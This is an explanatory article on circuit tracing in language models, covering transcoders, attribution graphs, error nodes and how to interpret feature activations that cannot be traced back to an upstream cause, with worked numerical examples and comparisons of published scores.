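# Feature activations with no traceable upstream cause in transformer circuits

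## How do researchers trace what made a feature fire?

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the internal computations of neural networks in terms people can understand. A researcher first represents the model's activity on one prompt as a set of active "features", each of which responds to something fairly specific, such as a word, a topic or a letter that should come next. The researcher then works backwards from the output, identifying the features that made it more likely, the earlier features that made those fire, and so on back to the words of the prompt. Often the trace reaches the prompt, but sometimes it stops at a feature that fires strongly although nothing earlier accounts for it. How to interpret such a feature depends on what the method counts as a cause.

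### The transformer in outline

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of one layer at one token position as two additions:

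x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each part only adds to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier parts. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Circuit tracing depends on being able to separate this sum into its terms.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Each head has a QK (query-key) circuit, which sets how much weight a position gives to each earlier position, and an OV (output-value) circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The OV circuit is a linear map, but the weights the QK circuit produces, called the attention pattern, depend on the text in a nonlinear way. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

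Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. The usual account is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and the concepts overlap.

### Features and dictionaries

To undo the overlap, researchers train a second, much wider network on the model's activations. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that this network is typically at least 32 times as wide as its input. The set of features it learns is called a dictionary, and each feature is a direction that is active on few inputs. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers run a large body of text through the model and read the passages on which the feature fires most. In GPT2-small, Dunefsky and colleagues found a first-layer feature that seems to respond to Polish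 and similar surnames. The tokens that contribute most to it are "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

The oldest kind of dictionary in this line of work is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs an activation vector from a few active features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

where the v's are the feature directions, the f's say how strongly each feature fires, b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. They joined such features into graphs for particular behaviours and kept the leftover term in the graph as a node of its own. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas a graph of raw neurons needed around 1,500 to explain half.

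The edges were the difficult part, because an SAE feature before an MLP affects an SAE feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The influence of one feature on the other therefore changes with the input, and Marks and colleagues had to estimate it with linear approximations. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided the problem with transcoders. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features, so it approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE only describes the activations at one point. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it does. The direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same position is the earlier feature's activation times the inner product of its decoder vector with the later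 feature's encoder vector. This inner product is the same on every prompt. Transcoder features also seemed about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE.

A transcoder for a single layer still has a drawback. The same concept tends to turn up as a separate feature in layer after layer, and graphs fill with near-copies. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) deals with this by letting each feature contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper from the AI company Anthropic that set the pattern for most later work, compute the activations of all features at layer ℓ as

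a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( Enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at that layer and Enc(ℓ) is the matrix of encoder vectors. The product inside the brackets is the pre-activation. JumpReLU passes it through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from that layer and every earlier one:

ŷ(ℓ) = Dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + Dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + Dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

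Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty that grows with the activations and then levels off. The penalty pushes most features to zero. Researchers hope that features trained to reproduce the outputs accurately, with few active at once, will also follow the model's own intermediate steps, but the objective does not require this.

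### The local replacement model

Researchers can replace a model's MLPs with the features of a trained CLT, which gives a rough copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested such copies of an 18-layer research model on prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The copy made with their largest CLT gave the same most likely token as the original on half of these prompts. Errors compound from layer to layer, so to study a single prompt they build a closer copy, called the local replacement model.

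Researchers start with the same substitution, replacing the model's MLPs with features. They then run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the denominators its normalisation steps use to rescale the residual stream, and treat both as constants. Finally, at each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction of it. Every activation and output of the rewritten model then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

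The match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. They check for such differences by changing features in the original model and seeing whether this has the effects the graph predicts.

The attribution graph is a map of this rewritten model, with four types of node:

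- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each position;
- error nodes, which hold the corrections, one for each layer and position;
- output nodes, one for each candidate next token under study.

Edges run from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so it can help explain why a feature fired, but the graph doesn't show what caused the error itself.

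### What an edge measures

The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's pre-activation would rise for each unit of that activation. To find w, one follows every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. A route may stay at one token position, along the residual stream, or pass through the OV circuit of one or more attention heads, in which case the recorded attention weight multiplies it. For an embedding or error node the formula is the same, except that the node's own vector takes the place of activation and decoder.

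In an invented example, a feature on an early word has activation 4, and a head at a later position attends to that word with weight 0.5. After passing through the head's OV map, the feature's decoder vector has an inner product of 0.6 with the target's encoder vector. Leaving normalisation aside, w along this route is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the contribution is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If the target's pre-activation is 3, this route supplies 40% of it.

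Percentages of this kind make sense only if contributions add up, and that is what the freezing achieves. Three things in a transformer would otherwise prevent it. MLPs are nonlinear, but the features have replaced them, and each feature is a node where one route ends and another begins, so no edge passes through an MLP. Attention patterns change when the residual stream changes; once they are constants, a head's output is a fixed weighted sum of linear maps. Normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, and with that number fixed, it merely rescales. What remains between one feature and the next is linear. The residual stream is a sum, a linear map of a sum is the sum of the mapped parts, and so the pre-activation h(t) splits into one term for each earlier node:

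h(t) = sum of A(s→t) over all earlier nodes s

Ameisen and colleagues print this formula with w instead of A. It needs A to be consistent with their definition of an edge and their statement that the pre-activation is the sum of the incoming edges.

The printed version also has no constant terms, and real dictionaries usually have them. Hanna and colleagues and Dunefsky and colleagues both include a bias in the encoder and another in the decoder, as do Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a library for training CLTs. An encoder bias adds a fixed amount to the pre-activation whatever the prompt. A decoder bias adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, which later encoders then pick up. None of the four node types holds these amounts. Error nodes do not absorb them either, if one defines the error, as Hanna and colleagues do, as the true MLP output minus the full reconstruction,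 since the reconstruction already contains the decoder bias. The full equation is therefore

h(t) = sum of A(s→t) over all earlier nodes s + c(t)

where c(t) collects the target's encoder bias, the decoder biases of earlier layers as they reach the target, and any biases in the model's own attention and normalisation steps. On most features c(t) may be small. But a feature with a large positive c(t) could fire with little help from any node, and a list of its incoming edges would not show why.

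Ameisen and colleagues use arithmetic to show how the additive form restricts what a single feature can do. Suppose a feature takes input from two numbers and fires for 1+4 and for 2+3. Its pre-activations on those two sums add up to the same total as its pre-activations on 1+3 and 2+4, so it must also fire on at least one of those wrong pairs. A feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. It needs input from intermediate features, which do appear in graphs of addition problems. One example is a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

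Researchers compute all the edges into a target with one backward pass through the frozen model, and repeat this for each target. To trace a feature, they rank its incoming edges by size, follow the largest back to their sources, and repeat the process there. Full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so researchers usually prune them before reading them.

### Tools and dictionaries in use

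Anthropic published its method in March 2025, with a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of its production models, but did not release its training code or dictionaries, which others then rebuilt. Hanna and Piotrowski, as fellows at Anthropic, wrote circuit-tracer, an open library that computes these graphs for public models and can be used through the website Neuronpedia. EleutherAI released a second library, and Goodfire made its own version to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. In a joint post of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from these organisations and Google DeepMind reported that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, "with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces". They also compared dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders of the same total size, though not dramatically.

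Researchers still use both CLTs and per-layer transcoders because CLTs take more compute to train. A CLT feature needs a separate decoder for every later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the model's depth. Draye and colleagues needed 17 hours on eight H100 processors to train a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. A May 2026 copy of the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists CLTs for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B, but only per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 (up to 14 billion parameters) and Gemma-3 (up to 27 billion).

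Three papers from 2026 build on this earlier work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the same edge formula to a Gemma-3 model that takes images as well as text. *Circuit-Diff* compares graphs of Gemma-2 2B before and after an edit to a stored fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses another language model to group and label features, which is otherwise slow work. Most of what researchers outside the large laboratories can check about tracing therefore concerns models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

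### A trace that reaches the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their method with an invented organisation. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG", which completes the acronym. The question for the graph is where "DAG" came from. (It is a single token here, because the tokenizer marks capitals separately.)

Tracing back from the output, researchers first reach a feature that promotes "DAG" itself. Its incoming edges come from features that promote D as the first letter, A as the second and G as the third, and from one that promotes the pair "DA". Each single-letter feature has incoming edges from features active on the matching word ("Digital", "Analytics" or "Group"), and those features trace back to the tokens. The edges from word features to letter features cross token positions, so they run through attention heads.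 The heads' OV circuits copy information about the word to the end of the prompt, where MLP features amplify it. The word features also have direct edges to the output that pass only through attention heads. Other features, active inside acronyms and after an opening N, help explain why the model produces an acronym and why it does not repeat the N.

The researchers simplified this picture by hand. Three separate features fire on "Digital", for different capitalisations and contexts. Because all three feed the same later features, the researchers merged them into one group, which they call a supernode. Labelling and grouping features depends on human judgement, and the researchers found no automatic method that could replace it in every case.

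They then tested the graph on the original model. They reversed the sign of every activation in one group of features at a time and observed the downstream effects, holding attention patterns at their recorded values. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the "DA" features, as expected if both words feed them. This is about as good as a trace currently gets, because each important feature has named sources, the sources lead back to tokens, and interventions have the effects expected from the edges.

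The word "National" in the name has very little influence on the output in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting which tokens the attention heads attend to. The graph omits such effects because its attention patterns are frozen.

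## What does it mean for an active feature to have no upstream cause?

Ameisen and colleagues report a case in which tracing failed almost completely. They gave a model a harmful request in scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. Features related to refusal were active where the reply begins, but the researchers could not trace them back to the request because almost all the nodes on the request's tokens were error nodes, which have no incoming edges.

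This left open the important question of whether the model had worked out what the request was for or had reacted to the odd spelling. The refusal looks the same either way, and a trace could have helped to tell the two apart. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also ran into this obstacle, and wrote in their joint post that error nodes are often so common that they block the tracing of important circuits.

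Related features have recognisable inputs elsewhere. In the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for specific categories of harm feed into features for harmful requests in general. So there is little reason to think features of this sort generally lack causes that people can name.

### Why every activation has a cause

The refusal features had a cause. The tokens and the weights determine a transformer's forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction, so running it again on the same prompt gives the same activations, apart from rounding. This holds for the errors too, since the MLP output and its reconstruction both depend on the residual stream, which depends on the tokens.

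The local replacement model leaves out the causes of errors, because researchers add each recorded error back as a constant. If someone changed a word of the prompt, the errors in the original model would change, but those in the replacement model would keep their old values. Errors are therefore outside inputs to the replacement model, just as tokens are. A trace that ends at a token still explains the feature's activation, because anyone can see what the token is, but a trace that ends at an error leads only to a vector that no one has interpreted.

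A feature's incoming edges and the constant c(t) add up exactly to its pre-activation, as long as no edges have been dropped. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies circuit tracing to transformers that generate images, states this condition. An unpruned graph, together with the constant, therefore accounts for all of a feature's input. Saying that a feature has "no upstream cause" can only mean that no one has identified the cause, because much of the input comes from terms that do not lead to a known feature or token.

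### What counts as an orphan activation

A strong feature activation that identified upstream features and tokens do not account for could be called an orphan activation. The term applies to one feature at one token position on one prompt, relative to a particular dictionary and graph. The same feature may have clear upstream causes on another prompt.

The definition covers only strong activations because weak ones are hard to interpret anyway. Ameisen and colleagues note that weak activations are often polysemantic, meaning that the feature responds to several unrelated things. Strength is best measured relative to the feature's own range over a large body of text. The researcher must also choose how much of the input known parents have to supply to "account for" an activation. A researcher who requires 90% will find many more orphans than one who requires half.

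A feature with well-labelled parents is not an orphan on this definition, but its trace may be less informative than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues count the gap between people's descriptions of features and what the features represent as another major source of error, because the descriptions are usually too coarse to predict exactly when a feature fires.

There is no settled term for an active feature with no upstream cause, and "orphan" already has another meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use it for a feature that has no close counterpart in a second dictionary trained from a different random starting point. Whether a feature recurs across training runs does not determine whether its activation on a given prompt can be traced to a cause. Many of their orphans were also quite interpretable, so the word does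 not imply that a feature is meaningless.

### The error share

The simplest measure of how far error nodes are responsible for an activation is the error share. It comes in two versions:

absolute error share = sum of |A(e→t)| over error nodes e ÷ sum of |A(s→t)| over all nodes s

signed error share = sum of A(e→t) over error nodes e ÷ h(t)

The absolute version follows a step that Ameisen and colleagues use to rank nodes. They replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then rescale the weights into each node to sum to 1. The error share is the fraction of that total that comes from error nodes. The signed version keeps the signs of the weights and compares the error nodes' contribution with the pre-activation they help produce.

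Suppose a feature has a threshold of 4 and the following inputs, with no constant term:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| A known feature | +1.5 |
| Another known feature | +0.5 |
| 200 features contributing +0.01 each | +2 |
| An inhibiting feature | −1 |
| Error nodes | +7 |
| Pre-activation | 10 |

The absolute contributions add up to 12, so the absolute error share is 7/12, or 58%. The signed share is 7/10, or 70%. The two differ because the inhibitor increases the absolute total but reduces the signed one. A stronger inhibitor widens the gap. If it contributed −5, the pre-activation would be 6, the signed share 117% and the absolute share 44%. A signed share above 100% means that the errors supply more than the whole pre-activation and that the other inputs, taken together, reduce it.

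The absolute share also depends on how the error nodes are grouped. The +7 might be the sum of +9 from one layer and −2 from another. Counting these separately gives an absolute share of 11/16, or 69%, while merging them into one node gives 58% again. Mazur and colleagues merge nodes across positions to make their graphs smaller. They warn that merging preserves the total but can hide cancellations. The signed share stays at 70% however the errors are grouped.

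Neither version properly accounts for the constant term. If biases supplied 8 of the 10 units, the error share could be close to zero even though the feature had no identifiable parent.

Telling whether the feature would have fired without the errors requires the threshold as well as the error share. Removing the 7 units of error leaves a pre-activation of 3, which is below the threshold of 4, so JumpReLU returns zero and the feature does not fire. With a threshold of 2, the feature would still fire with an activation of 3, although the error share would be the same. In the original example, removing both known features and all 200 small ones leaves 6, so the errors are enough to keep the feature on without the other inputs, which could not switch it on by themselves.

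Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studies this dependence on a cut-off. A feature's margin is the distance its score must move before the feature switches on or off. In the example the margin is 10 − 4 = 6, and the errors contribute 7, more than the margin. Li found that setting a single feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases in five public pairs of SAEs. Those SAEs keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, so features compete for places, and the rates may be quite different for the JumpReLU dictionaries common in circuit tracing. Both designs still have an abrupt cut-off, and a feature that crosses it jumps between zero and a sizeable activation. Edge weights alone do not predict such a jump.

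The subtraction in the example is also only a first step towards predicting the model's behavior, because it removes just the errors' direct contribution to this feature. Deleting the errors from the whole computation would also change other features, and so change this feature's remaining inputs.

### Small inputs and distant errors

A feature can seem to have no traceable cause even when its error share is low. Suppose 900 features contribute 0.01 each and one error node contributes 1. The pre-activation is again 10, and the error share is 10%. But each of the 900 features supplies only a thousandth of the total, so a graph that drops every edge below some fixed size, as Mazur and colleagues' graphs do, could omit all 900. It would then show a strongly active feature whose only parent is an error node, although known features supply 90% of its input.

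Whether this feature counts as an orphan depends on what the 900 upstream features have in common. If most of them respond to French text, the researcher can merge them into a supernode, and the feature has a clear cause. If they have little in common, the researcher knows every small contribution but still has no explanation that a person could use.

A feature can also depend on error nodes indirectly. Suppose feature T gets 80% of its absolute input from feature U and 20% from token embeddings, while U gets 75% from error nodes and 25% from embeddings. None of T's direct input comes from error nodes, but 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of its input traces back to them through U. U is the feature without a traceable cause, and T is affected because it depends on U.

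For a whole graph, researchers can do this calculation with a matrix. Let A be the table of rescaled absolute edge weights, with one row for each target and one column for each source. Ameisen and colleagues add up the paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Each entry of B gives the combined strength of all paths from one node to another, where a path's strength is the product of its edge weights. B can also be pictured as a random walk backwards from a feature. Each step moves to a parent with probability equal to that parent's share of the input, and the walk stops at a token or an error. The sum of the entries of B for the error nodes is the chance that the walk ends at an error, which is 60% for T.

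Some evidence suggests that path strengths of this kind correspond to effects in the real model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72, which is good for a crude measure that ignores whether an influence is positive or negative. But they switched off features, not errors, so the result only indirectly supports using path strengths for error nodes.

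The error nodes were on the words of the scrambled request, and the refusal features were at the start of the reply. Attention heads could have carried the errors directly to the refusal features, or the errors could first have activated other features that then led to refusal. The published description fits either possibility. The difference matters in practice because only in the second case would the trace reach an intermediate feature whose meaning might give a clue to the cause.

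### Is an error node a failure of tracing or part of the computation?

An error node contains whatever the dictionary left out and, with the sign reversed, whatever the dictionary wrongly added. Suppose the true output of an MLP raises a later feature's pre-activation by 2. If the dictionary's active features contribute nothing, the error node contributes +2, which the model really wrote to the residual stream. If the dictionary's features contribute 5, the error node contributes −3, which only cancels the dictionary's mistake. The same error vector may do both, since it has many dimensions and the dictionary can leave out one concept while wrongly adding another.

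Evidence from SAEs suggests that the part of an activation they miss matters to the model's computation and has more than one component. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation. The map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. They suspect that much of this predictable part consists of features the dictionary has not yet learned. In the middle layers they studied, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew wider with the number of active features held fixed. This suggests that it contains structure that more features of the same type may not capture.

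They then replaced the true activation with its reconstruction and added back one part of the error at a time. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Both parts contain information that the model uses, so it would be wrong to treat an error node as mere noise. The exact proportions may not carry over from SAEs to the transcoders used in circuit tracing.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that the scrambled request is unlike typical prompts, so the dictionary was likely to predict the model's activity poorly. If so, the many error nodes reflect limits in what the dictionary had learned to reconstruct, and they don't show that the model did anything exotic. The model still used the MLP outputs that the dictionary failed to reproduce.

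### Three explanations for a missing cause

Sometimes a feature seems to have no upstream cause because the tracing is incomplete. Known features or tokens could express the cause, but the method left them out or the researcher overlooked them. This can happen because attention patterns are frozen or because computing resources are limited. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) restricts attribution to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. Mazur and colleagues allow at most 1,000 backward passes per graph, which take about 40 minutes on one H100 processor.

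The diagnosis depends on how a graph records the inputs it leaves out. Mazur and colleagues put the contributions of features they have not traced into separate "truncation-error" nodes, so that readers can distinguish them from reconstruction errors. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the pruned nodes towards the error terms. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a small graph leaves out, but the score doesn't separate inputs that can't be identified from identified inputs that were pruned.

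If incomplete tracing is the right explanation, a fuller trace should find parents with known meanings, and changing those parents should change the feature. The error share can be low, as in the example with 900 small inputs, where it was 10% and restoring the pruned edges would reveal nearly all of the feature's input. But it can be high when the dictionary has a feature for a concept at most layers and lacks one at a single step, because the concept then passes through an error node between easily recognisable features.

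Alternatively, the model may compute the cause in a form that the dictionary doesn't represent. The dictionary may simply be too small. Ameisen and colleagues say that part of the model's activity goes unobserved because their dictionaries are not large enough to have a feature for every concept the model might know. The dictionary may also fail to capture the shape of a representation. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers in a shape like a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Transcoder training rewards preserving information but not geometry, and attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover this structure. They instead contain lookup features for particular combinations of inputs.

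The addition case also shows that a method may miss how the model itself computes an answer without leaving an obvious gap in the trace. The lookup features can give the right answer on each prompt, and their trace reaches the input. An orphan activation appears only where the features translate the model's computation incompletely. In that case, the error share should remain high after the researcher restores every pruned edge, and the error's contribution should vary systematically with the relevant content of the prompt. Random variation would count against this explanation. A larger dictionary, or one of a different design, might eventually replace the error with interpretable features.

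The third explanation is that the feature, or its apparent lack of causes, comes from how the researchers trained the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case where they cannot yet tell whether this has happened. To predict a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the rhyme itself. The model may combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one mechanism into pieces that the model does not treat separately. If the transcoder split the mechanism, a search for the causes of any single piece wrongly assumes that the model computes that piece on its own.

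If a feature is an artefact of the dictionary, another dictionary trained on the same model might lack it or give it ordinary upstream causes. Intervening on the feature in the original model should also not have the effects that its label suggests. But comparing dictionaries provides only weak evidence by itself, because training from a different random start changes many features, including interpretable ones.

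These explanations are alternatives for any one part of a feature's input, but several can be true of the same activation. A dictionary artefact may lie in the target feature, while incomplete tracing and unexplained computation concern its sources. For example, the refusal features may have lacked a trace both because the dictionary handled scrambled text badly and because the graph didn't show why attention heads moved information from the request to the reply.

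The threshold makes it even harder to choose one explanation. In the earlier example, where 7 of the feature's 10 units of pre-activation come from error nodes, 3 of those 7 might come from a concept for which the dictionary has features at other layers, and the other 4 from something it does not represent at all. The feature still fires if only the 3 units are removed, leaving 7, or only the 4 units, leaving 6, but it stops firing if all 7 are removed. A researcher who tested the two causes one at a time would therefore find that neither was necessary, even though the feature needed at least one of them to fire.

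## How much of a traced computation comes from error nodes, and what do they contain?

Traces often stop at error nodes because even large dictionaries leave a noticeable part of a model's MLP outputs unreconstructed. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest dictionary for the 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%.

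These percentages make the errors look smaller than they are. A normalised error is usually the average squared length of the error vector divided by that of the vector the dictionary reconstructs. If the two figures follow this convention, an error of 11.5% means an error vector roughly 34% as long as the MLP output (√0.115 ≈ 0.34), and 21.7% means roughly 47%. Edge weights grow in proportion to length, not to its square. An error vector that points along a feature's encoder vector can therefore supply far more than 11.5% of that feature's input, while one perpendicular to the encoder vector supplies nothing. Researchers have to measure how much errors contribute on a given prompt in the graph itself.

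### Two scores for a whole graph

Ameisen and colleagues summarise the role of errors with two scores, which later papers have adopted. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a comparison of rules for choosing which features may be active, defines one of them, completeness, as a weighted average over nodes of the fraction of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than errors. Nodes with more influence on the output token get more weight. Completeness is therefore one minus a weighted average of the absolute error share.

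Ameisen and colleagues note that the replacement score, which concerns whole paths, equals the total influence of the token embeddings in the unpruned graph. In terms of the random walk backwards from the output, it is the chance that the walk ends at a token rather than an error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* describes the score as the fraction of influence from tokens to the output that passes only through non-error nodes, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes it in nearly the same way. Read literally, this fraction would always be 100%, because an error node has no incoming edges and so no path from a token can pass through one. The description makes sense only if the total also includes paths that begin at error nodes, a reading that Ameisen and colleagues' account supports.

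The earlier example of features T and U shows how far apart the scores can be. Suppose T is now the output node. A walk back from it ends at an error with probability 0.6, so the replacement score is 0.4. The completeness score is a weighted average of each node's non-error fraction. T has a fraction of 1 and a weight of 1. U supplies 80% of T's input and gets 75% of its own from errors, so it has a fraction of 0.25 and a weight of 0.8. The average is (1 + 0.2) ÷ 1.8, or 0.67. This is higher than the replacement score because none of T's direct input comes from errors, even though most of the trace ends at errors one step further back.

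Neither score includes the constant term c(t), so a feature that fires mainly because of its biases does not lower either one.

### How small gaps compound

Ameisen and colleagues use the example prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". Its CLT graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. The typical node is about equally well explained in both graphs, but paths traced back from the output reach the tokens much less often in the per-layer graph.

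The likely reason is that the walk has more steps to take. Suppose each step back has the same chance of avoiding an error, equal to the completeness score. The chance of avoiding errors over n steps is then the completeness raised to the power n. Ameisen and colleagues give average path lengths from tokens to output of 2.3 for a CLT graph and 3.7 for a per-layer graph. With these lengths,

0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60

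0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

which is close to the actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The calculation is only an illustration, because the path lengths come from a different prompt, an analogy about capital cities, and real steps differ in their chance of meeting an error.

An exact relation holds without the assumption of equal steps. Let v(t) be the probability that the walk passes through node t, counting the output as 1, and let e(t) be the absolute error share of t. The chance that the walk ends at an error is the sum of v(t)e(t). The average number of steps, L, is the sum of v(t) over all nodes with incoming edges. If completeness averages over these same nodes with weights v(t), then

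1 − replacement = L × (1 − completeness)

In the example with T and U, L is 1.8 and 1 − completeness is 1/3, which gives 0.6 as before. For the telephone prompt, the scores imply an average of about 2.0 steps with the CLT and 2.9 with the per-layer transcoders. These averages include walks that stop early at an error, so they need not match the path lengths from tokens to output. Under this relation, shorter paths can raise a dictionary's replacement score even if errors supply the same share of the input at each step.

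CLTs shorten paths by merging near-copies of a feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapses into features in layer 1. Such chains may be part of how the model works. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that later layers must keep amplifying old information to keep it readable. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which the city and country features reinforce each other. The CLT graph does not show these interactions. If they also occur in the original model, some of the CLT's higher replacement score comes from leaving out steps that the model takes.

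### Scores on open models

Draye and colleagues report higher scores for the CLTs they trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with replacement of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. These CLTs explain only 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so the high scores don't reflect unusually good reconstruction. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports high average completeness over 100 prompts, but a lower average replacement score.

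| Source | Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, same prompt | Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Draye and colleagues, two models | CLT | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, 100 prompts | Per-Layer TopK, 360 active features | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, same prompts | Cross-Layer TopK, 360 active features | 0.902 | 0.617 |
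| *Cross-Layer TopK*, same prompts | Cross-Layer BatchTopK, 289 active features | 0.889 | 0.578 |

These dictionaries can't be reliably ranked by comparing scores across papers, partly because having more active features can raise the scores without improving the reconstruction. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a JumpReLU dictionary had the second-highest replacement score of the four designs although it left the most variance unexplained. The paper attributes the high score to the dictionary's 452 active features per token, which provide more paths for influence.

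Taking absolute values probably adds to the effect. Two features that contribute +3 and −3 to a target cancel out, but they add 6 to its absolute input and so lower the error share. Errors within a layer and position aren't inflated this way, because a single node holds the whole error vector and any opposing parts have already cancelled.

Der and colleagues found another mismatch between scores and reconstruction. They trained SAEs on four layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and built graphs with one set of feature nodes for each turn of a conversation, rather than for each token. One of their designs, a nested dictionary, learns features for whole turns and single tokens together. It reconstructed single tokens slightly worse than an ordinary SAE (a normalised error of 0.167 against 0.162), but had the best completeness and replacement scores. Both scores also rose as conversations grew from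 two turns to six. Der and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that token embeddings may matter less in them, but they tested neither idea. Until someone does, a higher score on a longer prompt is weak evidence that its graph is more informative.

The definitions can also differ. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that on the website Neuronpedia, both scores count only features that belong to a group in the reader's chosen subgraph, so a graph can score badly just because no one has grouped its features yet. Even with the usual definition, software might include tokens and errors in the completeness average and count them as fully explained because they have no incoming edges, and so none from errors. That would raise completeness and break the exact relation above. The averages in *Cross-Layer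 TopK* would imply walks of about four steps, twice as many as in the telephone example. The graphs could be deeper, or the average could include different nodes.

### What happens when the errors are gone

The graph behind a replacement score includes every error, so its output always matches the original model's. A high score therefore does not mean that the dictionary could replace the MLPs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name, and measures replacement by running the model with the substitute parts and comparing its predictions with the original's.

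Removing the errors makes the results much worse, as the 50% match for the 18-layer model showed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, repeats this figure for prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text. But the test left out the tokens the model predicted most confidently, and the match would probably be higher on those.

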